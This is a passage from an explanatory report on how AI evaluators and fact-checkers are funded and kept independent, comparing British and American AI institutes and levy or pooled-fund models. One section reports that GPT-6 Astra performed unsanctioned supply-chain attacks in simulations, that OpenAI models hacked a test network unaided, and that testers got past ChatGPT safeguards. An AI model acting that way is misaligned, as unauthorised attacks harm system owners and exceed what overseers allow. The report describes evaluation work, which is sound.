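The administration also accused USAID of waste and political meddling, which gave foreign governments an excuse to act against groups it had funded, even after the money stopped. In February 2025, Serbian police cited the American accusations when they raided several organisations, including CRTA, which runs the fact-checking site Istinomer. In April, Poynter reported that the accusations were giving political cover for a crackdown on independent media in Eastern Europe.

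### Did the grants compromise fact-checkers?

MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy project, says that the Biden administration funnelled millions through the State Department and the National Science Foundation to "censorship outfitters masquerading as 'fact checkers'", and it lists American embassies among the sources. The list is evidence that the government paid fact-checkers, but not that any of them changed a verdict. A fact-checker funded to check politicians in North Macedonia had few chances to help an American president.

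There is better evidence that government money affected coverage. In December 2024 the French news site Mediapart and several partners reported that the US government could veto senior appointments at OCCRP and had funded investigations focused on particular countries, including Russia and Venezuela. OCCRP said that its donors had no influence over its reporting. Both accounts could be true, since a grant can lead an outlet to spend more time on Venezuela while its reporting there remains honest.

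Fact-checkers have some protection because the IFCN requires members that take money from any state to publish a statement explaining how they stop the funder from influencing their findings. This tells readers about the conflict but cannot remove it. In early 2025 Poynter published checks of claims about USAID, including the false claim that the agency had subsidised television hosts' salaries. The evidence supported the verdict, but readers who already distrusted fact-checkers could conclude that the field was defending one of its funders.

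The freeze took money from harsh and mild fact-checkers alike, so it reduced coverage but gave nobody a reason to soften a verdict. If a later administration restored grants only to recipients it liked, the surviving fact-checkers would have a reason to be careful about what they said.

Researchers could use the freeze to test whether the grants affected ratings. They could compare how organisations that had American grants rated claims by American officials before and after January 2025, using fact-checkers in the same countries that never had such grants as the benchmark. No such study appears to exist, and the loss of Meta's money would make the results hard to interpret.

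### The British and American AI institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute gives its budget and staff on its website. The American centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The main sources for it are Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026) and *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

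| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department |
| Yearly budget | £66 million (about $89 million) | About $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | NIST's budget slides give no number; no permanent director |
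| Legal basis | No act of its own | No act of its own; Congress sets aside money for it |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers, often before release | By agreement with developers |
| Publication | Publishes selected results | Stopped in 2026 |

The gap in funding may grow. In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Trump administration has asked Congress for more too, and wants to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. (The starting figure is slightly higher than the $10 million that US House members (2026) say Congress set aside.)

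Neither institute relies on fees from AI companies, but both need the companies' cooperation. The AI Security Institute says it has access to leading models before release and "privileged access" to how the companies develop them. It appears to have no legal power to demand either. METR is in the same position, except that a government can threaten to pass a law if a company refuses.

The institute also has personal links to the companies and the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead a governance team at OpenAI and advises the prime minister on AI. These links can help the institute get a minister's attention, but they would make it more awkward to write a harsh finding about OpenAI or the government's AI policy.

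The British government is putting £100 million into a new AI biosecurity laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic will together supply up to £200 million of resources, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Those resources may be computing power or access to models instead of cash. The laboratory is separate from the institute, and if the laboratory ever had to assess those companies' models, it would face a conflict of interest that the institute avoids by being publicly funded.

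### New names and new tasks

Both bodies began as AI safety institutes. In February 2025 Britain's Labour government replaced "Safety" with "Security" and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department dropped "Safety" too. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the latest American name follows a September 2026 order from Trump that told agencies to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

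The British change narrowed what the institute would examine without the government having to influence any individual finding. In the United States, the centre also acquired a commercial purpose. NIST (2026) lists its focus areas as spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, and keeping American AI secure. The budget request refers to "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors".

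An organisation with these goals has a reason to judge American models leniently, even though no American company pays it. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress broke it up in 1974, partly for that reason.

In late 2024, under President Biden, the American and British institutes jointly published pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, praises the centre's later public work and cites two evaluations, both of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These evaluations found security weaknesses that businesses would want to know about, and there is no sign the findings were wrong. But publishing bad news about a foreign competitor carries little political risk for an American agency.

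### Britain's report on GPT-6 Astra

On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published results that a government keen on AI might have preferred to keep quiet. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help.

The institute designed Zero Energy with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In an earlier test, the institute had planted a weak route for models to find, but this time it planted none. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Successful runs cost a median of about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

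The institute disclosed the test's limits. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. The institute also said the models may be able to do more than the test measured.

This is good evidence that a state body can publish alarming results about a powerful company, but it is a fairly easy test of independence. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale, and the institute's findings supported that rating. OpenAI could also point out that it had released the model with tighter safeguards. It would have been harder to publish a report that contradicted the company or embarrassed a British minister.

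In September, the institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised cyberattacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did (AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026)). This is less flattering to OpenAI than a finding that the model is good at hacking, which the company could present as a sign of progress.

The institute has not published a separate report on each of the more than 30 of the most advanced models that its parent department, DSIT, says it has tested. Its testers tell the companies about the weaknesses they find, and the companies try to fix them. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes testers getting past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. Outsiders cannot tell whether the institute held back a result to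 allow time for repairs or for some other reason.

Zero Energy also shows why steady funding matters. Twelve runs at around $168 each cost only about $2,000, but the institute spent five months building the network. Models beat it on its first use, so the institute must now build a harder one. An evaluator whose budget might disappear next year would struggle to hire people for this work.

### The American centre stops publishing

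In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which made part of the testing of AI models secret. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

A week later, Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish again where possible. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had still not resumed publishing.

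By then the White House was closer to the centre's daily work. The centre's director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and a successor resigned after a few months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that three senior officials would answer to two of the president's advisers. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think a closer connection could bring the centre more money and influence.

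No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding. Secrecy may also be justified, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals. But Britain's institute published the costs, success rates and limits of its test without revealing a method of attack. Neither body takes fees from the companies it tests, so the source of their money cannot explain why one publishes and the other doesn't. Their governments' decisions are a better explanation.

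### A framework nobody outside can read

The same executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers let the government see advanced models before release. The White House said it had finalised the framework on 1 August 2026, but did not publish it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the framework was expected to cover access up to 30 days before release.

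Most of what is known about the framework's coverage comes from people who attended meetings at the White House. They told Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It excludes open models, which no company can recall after release. Staff from the chipmaker Nvidia, whose chief executive favours open models, took part in meetings about the framework, but no public evidence shows that they caused the exclusion.

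Even the companies apparently lack a copy of the framework. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that they saw a draft and suggested changes but were later relying essentially on memory. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that it is unclear whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release that autumn, so the framework had not blocked its access by then. A future version of the framework could block it, leaving the institute with its full budget but fewer models to test.

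The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text of the Trump administration's AI testing framework, its legal basis and the names of the participating companies. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, with no oversight from Congress. The two sides reached an agreement in September. But in November the administration declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

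Under the American framework, the public cannot see which models the government has examined, the rules, or the results, whereas bond investors could at least read the ratings that issuers had paid for. If officials favoured one company, or approved a model because its maker was a political ally, outsiders would have almost no way to find out.

### Protecting a checker from its government

A long-term budget makes it harder for a minister to punish an unwelcome report by cutting next year's money. When Britain founded its institute in 2023, the Conservative government promised to maintain its funding for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. After winning power in 2024, Labour kept paying but changed the institute's name and remit within eight months, so the promise protected the funding but not the choice of what to check. An administration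 can also withhold money that the legislature has already approved, as happened to NED.

Statutory independence offers more protection. ARIA, a British research funding agency, has its own act of Parliament, passed in 2022, and must lay its accounts before Parliament (ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026)). The act also prevents ministers from dissolving it in its first ten years. ARIA funds research and doesn't check anybody, but Parliament could give the AI Security Institute similar legal independence and a duty to publish. The US Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, does work closer to verification. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss them.

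Legal protection for an agency depends on the courts' willingness to enforce it. In 2025 Trump dismissed members of several agencies whose founding laws limited his power to remove them. The Government Accountability Office is safer partly because it answers to Congress rather than the president.

When several governments fund a checker, an election in one country is less likely to shut it down. METR already gets money from British and European bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, gets contributions from about 180 member states. The United States pays roughly a quarter of its regular budget, so an American withdrawal would hurt the agency but probably not close it. Shared funding has not guaranteed the agency access to sites, though. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency,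 and the inspectors had to leave the country.

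## Laws and pooled funds that separate paying from choosing

Governments can also make AI developers pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluators. A trial in Gujarat used this approach for pollution audits, as part of a package of reforms that made auditors report far more honestly. The Franken amendment would have done the same for some credit ratings, but Congress did not keep it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a compulsory pooled fund could do this for AI.

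### How the fund would work

A law would require AI companies to pay evaluation fees into a fund in advance. Companies whose models needed more work to evaluate would pay more. A publicly accountable body would approve the fees and the budget, and an outside auditor would check the fund's accounts every year.

An oversight body would decide which evaluators were qualified and inspect their work, but it would not evaluate AI systems itself. A separately governed fund administrator within the body would collect the money, assign the evaluators and pay them. AI companies and evaluators would have no role in governing the administrator.

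An evaluator would compete for a job by submitting a plan that set out its question, methods and the evidence it needed. A committee would reject technically weak plans before comparing prices. Its members would serve fixed terms and step aside if they had a conflict of interest. The company could object that an evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but could not pick a replacement.

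The administrator would pay in stages, for example when the evaluator finished collecting data, delivered evidence that others could inspect, and submitted its report. The administrator would not need to see the findings. The evaluator would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, so it would have no financial reason to understate or exaggerate problems.

The fund would also keep a protected reserve for repeating tests, re-testing repaired systems and responding to incidents. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block this work.

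In the leniency inequality, taking the choice of evaluator away from the company lowers q, and re-testing raises d. Evaluators could also lose their official approval if they do bad work, which raises R.

The plan would also give companies less control over access and publication. An arbitrator would issue binding rulings on disputes over what an evaluator may see. An evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not pass by withholding information. The public would get a statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limits, while the full report would go to the company and the oversight body.

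The plan lacks two strengths of the Gujarat trial. One is that researchers assigned auditors at random, so auditors could not win more work by pleasing anybody. Kalkar and colleagues' committee would choose evaluators by judgement, which gives evaluators an incentive to please the committee. The committee needs some judgement, because an evaluator who can test a children's tutoring program may know little about hacking. Choosing at random among the qualified bidders would reduce that incentive.

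In Gujarat, engineers could also measure the same chimney again, so auditors could be paid according to their accuracy. Nobody can re-measure the danger from an AI model as reliably. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Payment in stages therefore rewards an evaluator for doing the agreed work, whether or not its findings are correct.

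Assigning evaluators could also be slow. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading labs release a new model about every two months. If choosing an evaluator took six weeks and the evaluation took another six, the lab might release its next model before the results were ready. The committee could save time by rotating urgent work among evaluators it had already approved.

Some checks also don't need to be repeated for every model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes reviewing slow-changing matters, such as a company's governance and security, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor the parts that change fastest.

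Most of the institutions in Kalkar and colleagues' plan do not exist yet. Two of the paper's four authors organise a project that develops shared testing methods, and part of the fund would support that kind of work.

### The levy behind American audit oversight

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) models its method of collecting money on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit public companies. Congress created the board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. According to the paper, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud.

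Public companies provide most of its income through a compulsory levy. Under the PCAOB's *Section 7. Funding*, each company pays

total levy × (company's market value ÷ combined market value of all paying companies)

Market value here means the monthly average over the previous calendar year. Companies worth 75 million dollars or less pay nothing. Investment companies, such as mutual funds, pay only if they are worth more than 500 million dollars, and the formula counts a tenth of their value. Stockbrokers pay a separate levy.

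Suppose the levy has to raise $300 million and the paying companies are worth $60 trillion in total, after that adjustment for investment companies. A company worth $6 billion has one ten-thousandth of the total value, so it pays $30,000. A mutual fund of the same size pays $3,000. A company worth $200 million pays $1,000, and one worth $3 trillion pays $15 million.

Companies cannot easily avoid paying. They owe interest at 6 per cent a year after 30 days, and with limited exceptions an auditor may not sign a clean opinion on a company's accounts until the company pays.

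The formula helps answer the objection that a levy would burden small firms. In the levy's early years, Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit* reported that just under two-thirds of the companies would pay 1,000 dollars or less, while the largest 1,000 would pay 87 per cent of the total. A levy on AI companies could likewise exempt start-ups.

But the levy may be a smaller burden than the evaluation itself, since staff have to prepare for it and answer the evaluator's questions. Brundage and colleagues warn that a small start-up unable to go through even a basic audit might not launch its product. The problem would grow if the fund also covered companies that use AI but don't develop it, as Kalkar and colleagues want.

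The PCAOB is a weaker precedent for assigning evaluators, because its levy pays only for oversight. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so an auditor can lose a client by being strict. The board's inspections and penalties raise d and R but do not change q. Its history shows that a government can make thousands of companies pay for auditor inspections, but not that a central body could assign the auditors well.

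### Political pressure on the board

Because of the levy, the PCAOB does not depend on Congress for its yearly budget, but the levy does not protect the board from politics. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's members and approves its budget. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its work into the SEC, but the Senate removed that provision from the bill.

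The board survived, but it is shrinking. Its 2027 budget is $350 million, about $50 million less than in 2025 (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). In August 2026 the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has also proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would make the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

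The SEC plans to ease some audit rules that date from the Enron scandal. Accounting firms could lose more than $400 million in fees as a result, and they are trying to protect that income (Umesh 2026, *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk*, citing the Financial Times). Their objection to the change may be sound, but auditors profit from rules that require more auditing, just as AI evaluators will profit from rules that require more evaluation.

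Some of these changes may be sensible savings, and they do not prove that audits have become worse. But they show that a secure source of money is not enough to ensure independence if politicians control the budget, appointments and rules. An AI fund could have the same weakness, and anyone who captured its administrator would influence every evaluation it assigned.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) warns that recent Supreme Court decisions will erode neutral oversight by federal agencies. It still proposes a federal clearinghouse to accredit private AI auditors and assign them to audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove the overseer's board members, and giving people from outside the AI and auditing industries a strong presence on the board. Governments that compete over AI might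 struggle to agree on such a board, but no single election could replace all its members.

The payers can also gain influence. Another of Kalkar and colleagues' models is the system of fees that drug companies have paid since 1992 to help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products. A company cannot choose its reviewer, but Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its review deadlines with the industry.

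### Skilled persons, trusts and joint funding

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can make a bank or other regulated firm pay for a review by an outside expert, whom the law calls a "skilled person". The FCA can appoint the expert itself or let the firm appoint one the FCA approves.

Regulators could use the same power over AI companies without first setting up a permanent fund, and companies that gave no cause for concern would pay nothing. But someone has to suspect a problem before ordering a review. The regulator can also limit what the public sees. The FCA published only a summary of a skilled person's report on how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. A parliamentary committee released the full report in 2018.

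Meta funded its Oversight Board through a trust. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta first put in $130 million to cover six years, and it cannot take the money back. The trust's company holds the board members' contracts, and no one can end a contract unless separate trustees agree. Meta's fact-checkers had no such protection when Meta closed their American programme.

The board has given Meta unwelcome advice, for example about Community Notes. But it still needs Meta to top up the trust from time to time, as the company agreed to do in May 2026. The risk to members from displeasing Meta is small while the trust holds several years' money, but it grows as the trust runs down. Topping up on a fixed schedule, well before the money runs out, would reduce that risk.

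The Health Effects Institute, which studies the harm done by air pollution, gets its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's vehicle makers. One committee oversees its research and another reviews the results, independently of the sponsors and of each other. Because the agency and the vehicle makers often want different answers, the institute could lose the support of one if it slanted a result towards the other.

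In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of two large studies that had linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. Industry groups had disputed the studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed them. This is good evidence that a checker can disappoint companies that supply much of its money. However, the institute studies pollution in general and does not decide whether a particular company's car is safe to sell. It can also study the air without a carmaker's permission, whereas AI evaluators need access to a developer's models.

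Joint funding might work less well for AI if the government and the developers want the same answer. The American centre that tests AI models, for example, is also supposed to promote American AI.

### Voluntary funds

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a voluntary version in July 2025. Leading AI companies would each contribute 0.05 per cent of what they invest in developing general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to ease competition authorities' concerns about rivals pooling money. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period.

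At the proposed rate, five companies that each invested $60 billion a year would contribute $30 million apiece, or $150 million in total. That is about twice what METR raised in six months of 2026, but less than the $200 million a year that Anthropic alone expects to invest in evaluation through its partnership with Accenture. The rate might therefore be too low to fund evaluators who work inside companies all year.

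A voluntary fund would be quicker to start than a compulsory one, but a company that expected a harsh report could refuse to join. Companies that joined would pay for a reputation for safety that the whole industry could share. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would have this problem too, because its fees are optional.

Anthropic, which pays Accenture directly, has said it would prefer pooled or government funding. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic's policy framework also calls for licensed evaluators and safeguards against shopping for a favourable one. Fathom campaigns for independent verification organisations, so it has reason to welcome Anthropic's endorsement.

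Brundage and colleagues list levies, pooled funds and payment by insurers, which lose money if they underestimate a risk, as options for paying auditors, but do not recommend one. They think banning pay tied to the result, as the AEF-1 standard does, is not enough. In January 2026 they called for progress towards alternatives by the end of the year. By early December, no fund appeared to be assigning and paying evaluators of the most advanced models.

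### What the 2026 laws require

American lawmakers have mostly started with rules about who may evaluate AI. The table follows Kalkar and colleagues' survey of laws and bills and adds the White House accord.

| Measure | Who must be evaluated | Public role in choosing the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed September 2026 | Nobody | The state can approve evaluators, and AI auditors must register by 2029 |
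| Connecticut's HB 5222, passed May 2026 | Nobody; companies can volunteer | The state approves up to five evaluators for a pilot |
| Illinois's SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Large developers of the most advanced AI, every year from 2028 | Auditors must be competent and financially independent of those developers |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act, introduced July 2026 | Very large developers of the most advanced AI, every six months | The Commerce Department would license evaluators |
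| White House accord | Nobody by law | None |

The survey mentions no levy or pooled fund in any of these laws and bills, and no public body that would assign evaluators to companies. Unless regulators add such a system, developers will probably choose and pay their own evaluators. Licensing can exclude incompetent evaluators, but a developer can still pick the most lenient licensed one.

California has set up a process for approving evaluators but doesn't require anyone to use them. According to Johnson (2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*), Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies, and what should count as an adequate audit. The experts were due to report in November.

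In Connecticut, passing an evaluation can help a company defend itself if someone sues it, so companies have a reason to look for an easy evaluator. If each evaluator wrongly approved a bad system 20 per cent of the time, as in the earlier rating-shopping example, a company that could try all five evaluators and reveal only a favourable result would get a bad system approved 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The state could prevent this by assigning the evaluator or publishing every attempt.

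Illinois has gone furthest by making audits compulsory, and the effect will depend largely on how it interprets "financially independent". If the term rules out any fee from a developer, somebody else will have to pay the auditors. If it rules out only shares and similar ties, an auditor could still get most of its income from one developer.

Brundage and colleagues point out that rules in other fields often set the threshold for concern at 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees coming from a single client. An AI evaluator with five clients paying equal fees would get 20 per cent from each, which exceeds both thresholds. A big consulting firm could easily stay below them because of its other work, even if it also sold the developer's products.

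Illinois will also need enough auditors by 2028. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of the most advanced AI. A shortage also weakens any system for assigning auditors. Gujarat had more willing auditors than the trial needed, but an AI committee might find only one qualified evaluator who was available and had no conflict of interest.

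Brundage and colleagues suggest widening the choice of auditors by training academics and by letting people who recently left AI companies do narrow technical work under a lead auditor with no such ties. Many of the paper's authors work for evaluators that would gain from compulsory audits, though the shortage of auditors is real.

The federal proposals also have weaknesses. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, the department that promotes American AI would also license its evaluators. A separate discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That could help a small evaluator publish an honest finding without fear of being ruined by a lawsuit, but it would also reduce R for a careless evaluator. Brundage and colleagues would protect only auditors who follow accepted good practice.

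The White House accord is voluntary, and Kalkar and colleagues say it endorses the current arrangement, in which developers choose and pay for their own evaluations. They compare this to issuers paying for credit ratings before 2008. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also criticises the accord, asking who will audit the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules on who may provide them.

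### Risks that nobody assigns

A well-run fund could still pay for the wrong checks. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Making auditors independent does not help job applicants if the law does not cover the software that rejected them.

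The newer laws could leave similar gaps. Illinois's audits and the FRONTIER AI Act focus on catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The government would therefore not act under that bill against a hiring program that unfairly rejected thousands of people.

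Evaluators may also overlook the same dangers because they think alike. Kalkar and colleagues quote the Center for Democracy and Technology's warning about a "monoculture" among evaluators and AI company staff who share social circles and ideas about risk. Assigning a different evaluator would help little if all the candidates had similar blind spots.

Kalkar and colleagues would choose what to evaluate based on how people use a system. A model might need an independent check if it screens job applicants, but not if it only drafts emails. They want lawmakers to set the criteria so that evaluators cannot create work for themselves or impose their own priorities. However, lawmakers may take years to notice a new problem, and the fund's reserve would mostly pay for repeating earlier tests or responding after an incident. Setting aside a small part of the money for risks proposed by researchers,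 workers or the public would let evaluators look for some dangers before the law covers them.
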